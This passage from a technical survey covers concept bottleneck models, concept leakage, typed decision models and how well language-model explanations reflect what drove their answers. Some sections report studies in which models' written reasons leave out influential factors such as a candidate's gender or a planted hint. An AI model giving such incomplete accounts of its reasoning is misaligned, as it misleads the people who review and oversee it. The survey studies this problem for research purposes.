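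Corrections went to the concepts most likely to flip the label, and only on robots where that chance exceeded 20%. The table shows accuracy with no corrections, with at most one correction per robot, and with every concept corrected on the selected robots. The corrections are always right, and the figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Concept set | Standard | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
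| True | 84.5 → 91.8 → 92.0% | 84.2 → 87.8 → 89.2% | 86.8 → 87.2 → 90.2% | 87.3 → 85.0 → 91.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6 → 83.5 → 85.7% | 85.8 → 88.0 → 87.6% | 86.1 → 84.7 → 86.1% | 74.0 → 72.5 → 84.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9 → 60.8 → 53.6% | 84.8 → 84.8 → 84.8% | 82.1 → 81.8 → 73.8% | 83.8 → 66.2 → 72.9% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 → 66.6 → 64.1% | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.2% | 83.0 → 83.1 → 68.7% | 84.5 → 67.6 → 70.5% |
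| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 → 71.1 → 68.4% | 83.8 → 83.7 → 83.7% | 84.9 → 84.6 → 71.2% | 85.4 → 70.7 → 72.7% |

An ordinary neural network reaches 88% accuracy on this task. With the true concepts, one correction per robot is enough to raise the standard model's accuracy above that. The same kind of correction lowers accuracy by 11 points when the concepts are machine-labelled, and correcting everything leaves the model little better than chance. The concept embedding model (CEM) seems unaffected on the automated sets mainly because the rule selected only about 5% of its robots for correction.

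In the three automated rows, the "standard" model is a label-free one that learns its concepts from CLIP, so both the model and the labels differ. The other three architectures don't have this problem, and ECBM and ProbCBM also lose accuracy in these rows when every concept is corrected.

### Feeding back the model's own answers

A true answer can lower accuracy either because the answer itself leads the front-end model to a wrong prediction or because entering any answer removes information the model was using. To tell these causes apart, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections using the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no, in place of the true answers. For example, if the detector scored a concept at 0.6, they entered "present". This keeps the prediction about the concept the same and removes only the extra detail in the score.

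In the lesion example, this turns 0.6 and 0.8 into 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, as it does when a reviewer enters the true values. The next table shows some of the robot results, counting only robots whose concepts the rule selected.

| Concept set | Model | Change with own answers | Change with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | CEM | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Discovered | CEM | −18.0 points | +9.3 points |
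| Machine-labelled | Label-free | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| Machine-labelled | ECBM | −44.5 points | −43.2 points |
| Written by a language model | Label-free | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |

A drop when the model's own answers are rounded isn't enough to diagnose leakage, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. CEM loses 16 points that way even with the true concepts. Comparing the two columns is more informative. With the true and discovered concepts, every architecture did better with true answers than with its own rounded ones. On the automated sets, true answers gave little or no improvement, so the front-end model was hardly using what the concepts mean.

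The same failure appears outside the robot world. On Derm7pt, where corrections greatly helped a model trained on clinicians' labels, supplying the true values of up to five concepts lowers a label-free model's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.2%. On 25 bird species from CUB, correcting all concepts lowers the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, though that result comes from a single run.

A team can run this test with the ranking it plans to use, on a sample with trustworthy concept labels. If the true labels don't produce better outputs than the model's own concept predictions, a better ranking won't help, because reviewers would spend their time on corrections that leave the output no better or make it worse.

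### Concepts missing from the list

The discovered set has no "pointy feet" concept. Annotators would instead list the six foot types in the training images, such as "square and flat". The test robots have ten foot types, and 40% of the test robots have a type that never occurred in training. For those robots, all six foot concepts are correctly absent, and the model can't represent whether the feet are pointy.

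After every concept is corrected, the standard model is right on 77% of the robots with unseen feet and 92% of the others. With the true concepts, the figures are 91% and 93%. Shin and colleagues found the same limit in synthetic data, where correcting every concept brought the error to zero when the concept list was complete but left it at around 13% when half the concepts were hidden.

A missing concept also distorts the ranking of those that remain. Suppose the designers of the lesion model had left out irregular vessels, and that half of all lesions have them, independently of the other two concepts. The best front-end model for pigmentation and dots would average over the missing concept:

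| Pigmentation | Dots | Output |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.43 |
| present | absent | 0.57 |
| absent | present | 0.73 |
| present | present | 0.86 |

If the clinic requires 95% confidence, or even 90%, this model never makes a diagnosis, whatever the reviewer finds. For the second lesion, where dots have a probability of 0.7 and pigmentation 0.5, the gain from checking the dots rises from 0.006 to 0.018, so the check looks three times as valuable as before even though it can no longer lead to a diagnosis. Cases that stay deferred after every concept is set to its true value are therefore worth collecting, because what they have in common may reveal which concepts the list lacks.

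Some architectures pass extra information from the image to the label, which could in principle make up for a missing concept. None of them beat the ordinary network on the discovered set, even with true answers. A simple classifier trained on CEM's values for robots with unseen feet recovered foot shape with 99% accuracy, but one trained only on familiar feet managed between 30% and 90%, depending on the run. The values therefore encoded foot shape, but in a form that a model trained on familiar feet couldn't reliably use.

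ProbCBM had a different weakness. When a reviewer corrects a concept, the model replaces the concept's representation with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If the detector can't recognise the concept, training makes the two vectors almost identical, so the correction has little effect. In a version of the task where 87.5% of the robots were Glorps, ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp, and its accuracy stayed at 87.5% after one true correction per robot. The same number of corrections raised the standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%.

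Designers can also effectively remove a concept while leaving its name on the list. Some teams constrain the front-end weights to match expert expectations, for instance by requiring that a symptom never lower the risk of disease. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight for knees to be zero or higher. The true weight is negative, so training set it to exactly zero. The removal is easy to miss because accuracy during training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Accuracy before corrections rose because the model now ignored the detector for knees, which was no better than chance.

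But knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting. With the weight at zero, correcting every concept added 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. The output is now the same whether or not knees are found, so their gain is zero and no ranking based on the output would flag them. A team that adds such a constraint should measure accuracy both before and after review.

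### When the concept labels are wrong

Wrong training labels damage both the detectors and the weights that a ranking depends on. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* flipped random concept labels on CUB and then gave the trained models the true value of every concept. Accuracy was 99.8% with clean training labels, 95.7% with 20% of them flipped and 53.1% with 40% flipped. At 20%, the most influential concepts for one sparrow species kept roughly their original order. At 40%, "grey back" had lost much of its weight and irrelevant concepts had gained some, so a ranking that accurately described the model would reflect these badly learned weights.

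The two faults Shin and colleagues identified are systematic, so a larger dataset wouldn't average them out. One is marking hidden parts as absent, which raised the error more than sevenfold on photographs where every concept prediction was already right. If a black tern's wing is hidden, the detector may correctly infer a black wing from the rest of the bird, but the simulated reviewer then overwrites that prediction with "not black".

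Suppose a hair covers the area of the second lesion where irregular vessels would be. If the reviewer enters "absent", the output falls from 0.906 to 0.489, although she has learned nothing about the vessels. The review form needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the concept's probability at 0.97. This option matters more when the ranking rule favours uncertain concepts, because such a rule can select hidden parts, as CooP did with the bird's closed wings.

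The other fault is majority voting within each species, which labels every black tern as having black underparts. Shin and colleagues found that, for the few with white underparts, the model tends to predict the right species only if it gets the colour wrong. A reviewer who correctly enters "white" can therefore turn a correct species prediction into an error. Shin and colleagues warn that the same could happen with sensitive concepts. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on majority-vote labels might classify an Asian physician as a physician only if it first predicts that the person is white.

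Majority voting also encourages a kind of leakage. Once the species determines every concept label, a detector can score well by recognising the species and predicting its usual features, without any evidence from the underparts. But using the raw labels lowers accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues kept the individual annotations for the 25 bird species above, the standard model was only 39.6% accurate before corrections and 70.6% accurate with every concept corrected.

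### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches the front-end model. Researchers call these rounded scores hard concepts. In the lesion example, rounding limits accuracy to 75% from the start, and a check can no longer lower it. Shin and colleagues found that models with hard concepts began with more errors on real data, but the gap closed quickly when the most uncertain concepts were corrected.

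Rounding removes real uncertainty along with the leak. A compromise that Shin and colleagues attribute to Havasi and colleagues is to draw yes-or-no answers at random according to the scores and average the outputs, which is uncertainty propagation by sampling. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 still produce different outputs. A front-end model trained on the true labels would output 0.5 for lesions with dots and 0 for the rest, so the averages would be 0.30 and 0.40. But confirming the dots would then move both to 0.5, the correct probability, instead of producing false certainty.

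Independent training reduces leakage further because the detectors are not rewarded for encoding the diagnosis and the front-end model cannot learn the code. Parisini and colleagues state that models with hard concepts and independent training have no leakage by construction. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei's group for a weaker form of leakage even with hard concepts. Both claims can hold if the models with weaker leakage were trained jointly or sequentially, since the pattern of a detector's mistakes can carry information about the class even when each answer is yes or no.

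A team that prefers joint training can put more weight on the concepts. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, this reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight stopped the models from learning the task properly.

All these remedies reduce accuracy the most when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. The independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A model with a side channel, which passed 500 extra unnamed values from the image to the label, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. He argues that incomplete lists are normal in practice and that some leakage is therefore necessary.

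Side channels often make a model unresponsive to concept corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong label predictions made after every concept has been replaced by its true value. This trains the model to use the concepts where they help and the side channel only for the remainder, which he calls benign leakage. With the penalty, models that had barely responded to corrections improved steadily as more concepts were corrected. An average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species also matched those of the independent model, about as many as two independent models share. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

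This is good evidence that leakage does not always ruin review. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can together change the output a lot even if none of them ranks in the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage may severely weaken the effect of corrections when the data change.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to encode that information in a concept such as tumour grade. A side channel with the right penalty would keep that information out of tumour grade, so that correcting the grade has a sensible effect. But the clinician couldn't check what the model had inferred about the spread, and if that inference is wrong, the recommendation can be wrong even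 when every listed concept is correct.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the task when concepts are incomplete, but rejects leakage between concepts in all cases. That distinction makes sense for review. If the score for a white wing also carries information about the belly, entering the wing's true value erases that information, and the reviewer cannot tell.

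If reviewers can label more concepts, extending the list is better than either alternative because it recovers accuracy through concepts they can check. Otherwise, a side channel is defensible if the team has tested that supplying correct concept values improves the output and tells reviewers that the output partly depends on information they won't see.

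## Ranking concepts and reasoning steps in language models

A language model can also produce the intermediate predictions that a reviewer checks. If it answers fixed questions with a probability for each answer, a team can rank the answers by gain, as they would concept predictions. But when the model writes its reasons in ordinary sentences, those have no probabilities attached, and no front-end formula gives the output that would follow from correcting one. Researchers then have to change part of the text, run the model again and compare the answers.

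### Concept layers and fixed questions

A concept bottleneck language model has a layer of named concepts between its input text and its output. For example, it might predict a restaurant's star rating from the opinions it detects in a customer's review. CEBaB, one of the datasets in the survey by Skirzyński and colleagues, has 15,089 restaurant reviews and four such concepts. Ranking concepts works the same way for text as for photographs. If the output is also text, a team first has to choose something to measure, such as the chance that a reply recommends surgery. The team can then estimate a concept's effect by comparing many replies generated with the concept switched on and off.

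*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes the usual interface for typed decision models, in which the caller supplies an input, a question and a list of possible answers with definitions, and the model returns a probability for each answer but no text. A developer can ask several questions about the same input and write a rule that turns the answers into an action. The questions then serve as concepts and the rule as the front-end model, so the network doesn't need a concept layer inside it.

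The approach is very new. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers posted within ten days of the release of Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe AI, on 15 September 2026. (TypeSafe says that Jev is not a large language model, but hasn't published its architecture.)

Suppose a coding agent wants to run a command. A rule blocks the command if it deletes files, reaches outside the project folder and doesn't have the user's approval. The model answers three questions:

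| Question | Probability of yes | Chance of blocking if yes | Chance of blocking if no | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it delete files? | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Does it reach outside the folder? | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Did the user approve it? | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.0096 |

The model is least sure about the folder, but the folder hardly matters if the user approved the command. The approval has by far the highest gain, although the model is 95% sure the user gave it. If a reviewer finds that the user didn't approve the command, the chance that the rule should block it rises from 2% to 45%.

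Most systems don't rank answers this way. Tang and Zheng found that systems commonly accept answers above a confidence threshold and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. With a threshold of 0.8, such a system would send the reviewer the question about the folder and leave the approval unchecked.

A hand-written rule has an advantage over a learned front-end model because it isn't trained on the model's scores, so it can't learn to exploit hidden information in them. But it still depends on a complete list of questions, and the gain calculation still treats the answers as independent. Although Jev answers each question without seeing its other answers, a misleading sentence in the input can distort several at once.

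### Whether the stated probabilities are good enough

The number that a typed model calls "confidence" may not be a probability. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, explains that for a question with k options, Jev calculates its confidence from the probability p of the top option as

confidence = (k · p − 1) / (k − 1)

If the developer asks about approval as a choice between two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.90. Entering 0.90 in the gain formula would nearly double the gain.

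Rounding can also change the order. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, so 0.97 can stand for 0.965, a difference large enough to reverse the top two concepts in the second lesion. Jev can also report 1.00, which leaves an answer with no gain. Brom found that a single typo could overturn a decision with a probability of 0.9999, so even a very high probability doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

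Jev's probabilities are often fairly well calibrated. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. But the error exceeded 0.05 on eight datasets, and Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22. Tang and Zheng cite a study of alignment failures in which pooling hid larger errors. The pooled error was 0.047, but the median error on the separate benchmarks was 0.168.

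The most accurate model may not have the best probabilities. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev answered 78% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.053, while the open model Intern-Decision-4B answered 71% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.015. Intern-Decision-4B might be the better choice for a system that ranks answers by gain.

A check on one kind of input may not hold for another. Brom chose a confidence threshold on English data so that Jev would be 95% accurate on the questions it answered. With that threshold, Jev met the target in only 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). Ordinary typing errors also made it miss accuracy targets that it met on clean text. Teams therefore need labelled examples from each language and source they plan to use.

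The wording of a question matters too. If a model gives "Did the user approve?" a probability of 0.95, it should give the negated question 0.05. If it gave the negated question 0.20 instead, the implied chance of approval would be 0.80 and the gain would more than triple. *JevBench* (2026) tests typed models for this kind of consistency with 240 invented cases. Every model did worst on questions paired with their negations, and for one awkwardly worded negation the two probabilities passed the test in only 7% of cases on average. Consistency alone proves little, because a baseline that ignored the input and gave all answers equal probability scored higher for coherence than any of the models.

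An option's name can affect a model's answer more than the option's definition does. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment that swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left the definitions attached to the original answers. Jev's ability to rank cases fell from 0.815 to 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. The problem is easy to miss because the name and definition normally point to the same answer, so a reviewer who reads a correct definition may assume that the model applied it when it only followed the name.

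Splitting a broad question into narrower ones gives a reviewer more specific things to check, but it can also change the decision. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) found that splitting decisions into stages raised accuracy for one of the two systems it tested and lowered it for the other. A developer should measure accuracy again after rewriting the questions.

Any ranking based on the model's own probabilities will miss some errors made with high confidence. In another experiment described by Tang and Zheng, researchers added text that was designed to mislead Jev but left the correct answer unchanged. It overturned 61.4% of the initially correct decisions, and most of those ended with a probability of at least 0.7 on the wrong answer. A neutral addition overturned only 2.2%. Truncated input can also cause errors. The multilingual version of Laya, an open typed model, cuts off inputs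 after 1,024 tokens (word fragments) without a warning, so a user's approval that comes later in the document is visible to the reviewer but never reaches the model. Random spot checks are a useful supplement because they don't depend on the model's confidence.

### Comparing an explanation with the facts that changed the answer

In many systems the concepts are facts stated in a prompt, and the model returns an answer with a written explanation. A reviewer might treat the facts named in the explanation as the list to check. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those facts are the ones that influence the answer.

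They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. They then collected 50 responses to each version from the model under test. A concept's causal effect is

CE = average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers to the original question)

where D is the KL divergence, and the average runs over the different changes to that concept. They also measured how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects and negative if they tend to mention the less influential ones. Because 50 responses give noisy estimates, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts and questions.

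Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Faithfulness, social-bias questions | Faithfulness, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The 90% interval for GPT-4o on the medical questions runs from 0.05 to 0.65, so the order of the models is not reliable. All three models are also old now. Still, the low medical scores show that these models' explanations were a poor substitute for a measured ranking.

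In one exam question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low, she is alert and oriented on arrival, and she refuses fluids and meals because she thinks she is fat. The model must choose her long-term treatment. The table shows three of the concepts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
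| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor who followed the explanation would check the patient's blood pressure and refusal, but the patient's mental status had the largest effect of any concept in the question.

The causal effect, like an attribution score, leaves out the chance that the stated fact is wrong, so it isn't enough to decide what to check first. A blood pressure copied from a faulty monitor may deserve a check before a well-documented mental state with a larger effect. For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues also only removed facts, because the consequences of changing a clinical value are hard to judge. Removing "alert and oriented" shows what happens when the information is missing, but a reviewer needs to know what would happen if the patient had been confused.

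A hospital could adapt the method by asking a doctor for a plausible alternative to each fact, estimating how often such facts are recorded wrongly, and applying the gain formula to the resulting answers. This would take a lot of computation, since a question with ten facts and one alternative for each needs 550 responses at 50 per version. The rewriting model can also make mistakes, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

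### Scoring a sentence by resampling

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often many sentences long, before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of each sentence by generating alternatives to it. An analyst has the model continue many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it, and records the final answers. The sentence matters if the two sets of answers differ.

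The new continuations sometimes begin with a paraphrase of the original sentence, which would hide its effect. The calculation therefore uses only those whose replacement differs in meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) writes the score as

importance = D(answers with the sentence replaced ‖ answers with the sentence kept)

Suppose a model reads a description of a lesion and writes, "The vessels are irregular, which suggests melanoma." Of 100 continuations that keep this sentence, 90 end in a diagnosis of melanoma, compared with 78 of 100 when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is 0.09 bits.

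*Thought Anchors* found that sentences that make a plan or deal with uncertainty scored higher than those that carry out a calculation or recall a fact, in both R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, two fairly small open models. The higher-scoring sentences are harder to review, because people can't check whether "let me try another approach" is true, as they can with a calculation or a fact. A reviewer can still judge whether a plan is sensible, but that usually takes more expertise.

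A sentence can also score low even though correcting it would change the answer. Resampling compares a sentence with what the model might otherwise have written. If the model makes the same arithmetic mistake in nearly every continuation, the answers will be similar with or without the sentence. Entering the right number could still change the answer, so a reviewer shouldn't skip a calculation just because resampling ranks it low.

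The other obstacle is the amount of computation resampling requires. If an answer's reasoning has 100 sentences and an analyst samples 100 continuations from each, scoring that one answer takes 10,000 continuations. The continuations get shorter towards the end of the reasoning, but together they contain about as much text as 5,000 complete answers. Resampling is therefore more practical for auditing a sample of cases than for preparing a list for every reviewer.

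### Why an important step can look unimportant

A model may repeat an idea after someone has removed it from its chain of thought. *Thought Branches* measures this as resilience, the number of times an analyst has to intervene to keep a sentence's content from coming back. It defines a second importance score, which compares the answers when the idea is absent from the whole chain of thought.

In the lesion example, suppose that 80 of the 100 continuations without the sentence mention the irregular vessels again later on, and 72 of them end in melanoma. Of the 20 that never mention the vessels, 6 do. Together they give the 78 diagnoses from before. Using only the 20 continuations without the idea, the chance of melanoma falls from 90% to 30%, and the importance rises from 0.09 to 1.49 bits. (The 20 continuations may differ in other ways too, so this simple comparison could exaggerate the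 effect.)

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its experiments deleted single reasoning steps or replaced them with filler such as repetitions of "Let me think...". In the vast majority of cases, this made no meaningful difference to whether the remaining reasoning was enough to reach the answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy in reasoning chains, which lets the model recover from the loss of one step. Its main experiments therefore keep a small group of steps and remove the rest.

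When two steps are redundant, each looks dispensable because either one is enough. This is the opposite of the problem with the two-box form, where checking one box was useless without the other. A ranking that tests one step at a time fails in both cases. It is often better for a reviewer to consider all occurrences of a claim together, because correcting it once and leaving three repetitions in place may have no effect.

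A reasoning step may also come too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer at the end of every reasoning step. Several families of reasoning models typically moved from unstable guesses to one confident answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Steps after this commitment boundary did not change the answer's probability. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

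This takes much less computation than resampling every sentence, and it gives a reviewer a reason to start with the steps before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues also trained small classifiers to locate the boundary from the model's internal activations, which requires access to the model. But their result is about steps the model wrote itself, so a correction inserted after the boundary might still change the answer.

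It is hard to tell what a reasoning step does from how it looks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) predicted that steps where the answer jumped without visible working would be essential, but cutting the reasoning at these steps gave better results than cutting it at random. A second prediction held up, since steps labelled as empty continuation were also better places to cut than random ones. The paper says that its main method measures when the model settles on an answer, not the causal importance of a step.

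### Editing one part of a written review

Some systems divide their reasoning into labelled sections, which makes it easier to change one section without changing the others. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Final Decisions*, a study of AI-assisted peer review of scientific papers. The model writes a summary, a critique and suggestions, and then decides whether to accept the paper. The researchers either added a pro-acceptance, pro-rejection or neutral statement to one section, or replaced the section with a note that it was missing. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older open model, on three collections of papers.

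When the decision depended only on the three written sections, changing the critique had the largest effect. It shifted the probability of acceptance by 0.47 to 0.49 on average and reversed about half the decisions. When the model could also read the paper, most edits had much less effect, but a negative statement in the critique reversed about 99% of the decisions.

Adding a sentence that favours rejection almost gives the model its decision, so these edits are unlike correcting a factual mistake. The edits also don't show that the original critique determined the original decision. A language-model judge rated how well the critique and suggestions supported the decision at only 1.3 to 1.4 out of 5, although it rated the match between critique and suggestions close to 5. So the model could write a coherent review, make a decision that the review didn't support, and still reverse that decision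 after one added sentence. Yuan and colleagues therefore claim only that the decisions are sensitive to the edits.

Their comparison with human reviews more closely resembles a reviewer's correction. They replaced the model's text with the matching sections of human reviews and scored the resulting decisions by macro-F1, which averages the scores for accepted and rejected papers and has a maximum of 1.

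| Information given to the model | PeerRead, human text | PeerRead, model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Critique only | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Summary, critique and suggestions | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| All three sections and the paper | 0.49 | 0.24 |

With the paper alone, the score was also 0.24. Better intermediate text clearly led to better decisions, but access to the paper reduced the benefit. Like the side channel in an image model, the paper lets information reach the decision without passing through the text that a reviewer can correct. The figures probably overstate the value of factual corrections, because a human critique often reveals whether its writer wanted to reject the paper.

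GPT-4.1 also did better with human text, scoring 0.67 on PeerRead with the human sections and 0.41 with its own. The cross-model comparison didn't repeat the edits, so it's unknown whether other models respond to a changed critique in the same way.

### What a reader can infer from written reasons

A model's written explanation can omit a factor that influenced its answer. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cited skills, personality and age. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman now had the other candidate's age and skills, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

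The models' explanations for their answers to the social-bias questions had a less obvious omission. When asked whether a rich or a low-income volunteer was incompetent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that they couldn't tell because the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about income, both models often chose one of the men. The question was just as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the models avoid choosing when the question mentioned social identity.

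*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) studies the same problem in reasoning models. The test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. When the model follows the hint, its reasoning counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) objects that the hint is unnatural and that the test gives one yes-or-no verdict for a whole response. It also offers evidence that the hint changes the reasoning. The paper calls a step consequential if it durably changes the model's expected score by at least 0.1. Responses typically contained at least one such step when there was no hint, but most contained none when there was, which suggests that the hint often fixed the answer before the reasoning began. Failing to mention the hint is still a real omission, but it doesn't show that the model's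 reasoning has as little effect on its answers to ordinary questions.

High confidence in an answer doesn't show that its explanation is trustworthy either. Brom found that typed models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its correlation with the faithfulness of explanations was never stronger than 0.38. Typed models don't write out their reasons, so these explanations came from analysing how words in the input affected the answer. A team that reviews only low-confidence answers may therefore miss cases where the model was right for a bad reason.

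A reader who has only the text can check whether its facts and calculations are correct and whether the conclusion follows from them. If the conclusion doesn't follow, as in many of the peer reviews, the answer needs another look, whatever caused the problem. But the reader can't tell from the text alone whether a factor it doesn't mention had an influence, or whether a mistake in one sentence made the answer wrong. To test the effect of a mistake, someone has to correct it everywhere it appears and run the model several times with and without the correction, since a single new answer may differ by chance.

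## What people do with flagged concepts

The simulated reviewers in most tests check every concept on the list and never make a mistake, whereas real reviewers skip checks, misread photographs and sometimes follow the model when it is wrong.

### Two experiments with real users

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 705 people in the UK. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged which of two similar species a sparrow belonged to. Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. The table shows how often participants were right, depending on the help they had.

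| Help | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Someone who copied the model would have scored 80%. In the email task, people did significantly better with any kind of help than with none, but the differences between kinds of help were not significant. In the bird task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group.

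Concepts seemed to help most with emails the model got wrong. On these, participants who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .047). In the bird task, the significant improvements were on photographs the model got right.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Including them, the group changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones in the email task, and 33% and 5% in the bird task, so most wrong concepts stayed wrong. At these rates, changes fix more concepts than they spoil only if more than 29% of the displayed email concepts, or 13% of the bird concepts, are wrong initially. Some changes may not have been meant as corrections, because the instructions also invited participants to explore how changing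 concepts affected the model's label.

In the bird task, participants were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. Without the people who never changed a concept, the interactive group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's. But people who choose to change concepts may simply be more attentive. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that excluding the same kind of participant made no comparable difference in the email task.

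There are two likely reasons why changing concepts didn't help with emails. The concepts, such as whether an email has an "operational tone", were vague. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds but only 74% for the emails. The email model also had little to gain from corrections. On 1,000 test emails, it was 92.3% accurate with its own concept predictions and about 93% accurate with the annotated values.

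The interface also let users overturn a prediction but not confirm a correct one that the model was unsure of. Clicking a concept switched it to the opposite value at full strength, and clicking again restored the model's original score. In the second lesion (pigmentation 0.5, dots 0.7, irregular vessels 0.97), confirming the dots would raise the output from 0.906 to 0.957, above the 95% that the clinic requires. With this interface, a reviewer could only mark the dots as absent.

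Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the groups. However, participants who had changed concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 versus 4 for emails and 4 versus 5 for birds. An exploratory analysis of the bird task suggests that wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label if they can't change those concepts. The evidence is weak. The two concept groups differed significantly (p = .042), but the drop among people who could only look at the concepts was not significant (p = .415).

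The bird experiment also lost 209 of its 551 participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and 130 of those who failed were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group were probably more careful than average, so the benefit of help may be somewhat larger than measured.

Everyone in the concept groups saw the same six concepts, so neither experiment tests ranking. With so few concepts, a ranking would have saved them little work.

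### A reviewer who is right 80% of the time

Skirzyński and colleagues' robot benchmark includes a simulated expert who answers each concept correctly 80% of the time. With the true concept set, the standard model starts at 84.5% accuracy.

| Reviewer | At most one check per robot | At most three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |

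With the fallible expert, the first check helped and later checks undid part of the improvement. The probabilistic and energy-based models did worse with this expert than with no checks, at every budget.

This is probably because the reviewer's answer replaces the prediction even when the detector is more reliable than she is. In the second lesion, an 80% accurate reviewer improves on the detectors for pigmentation and dots. On vessels, she replaces a prediction that is right 97% of the time with an answer that is right 80% of the time. Adding checks therefore reduces concept accuracy once the list reaches concepts that the detectors predict better than she does.

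Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the model to take this into account. Each detector can answer "present" or "absent", or pass the question to a person. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, whoever gives it, plus a cost λ for each question passed on. If the person is right with probability r, the expected penalty is lowest when the detector asks only if

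max(q, 1 − q) < r − λ

The left side is the detector's chance of being right. With r = 0.8 and λ = 0.15, the limit is 0.65, so the model would refer pigmentation to a person but not dots or vessels. The penalty is the same for every concept mistake, so the rule has the same weakness as ranking by uncertainty, which also puts pigmentation first.

The method can also hand the final decision to a person, which helps when the concept list is incomplete. But training it requires a record of people's answers alongside the true labels, and few datasets have one. Pugnana and colleagues mostly simulated those answers. On synthetic data, their simulated people were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. On the CUB bird photographs, they generated random answers from the annotators' stated confidence. The penalty λ needs careful tuning. When it was below 0.05 on the synthetic data, the system tended to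 leave every final decision to the human.

### A reviewer who isn't sure

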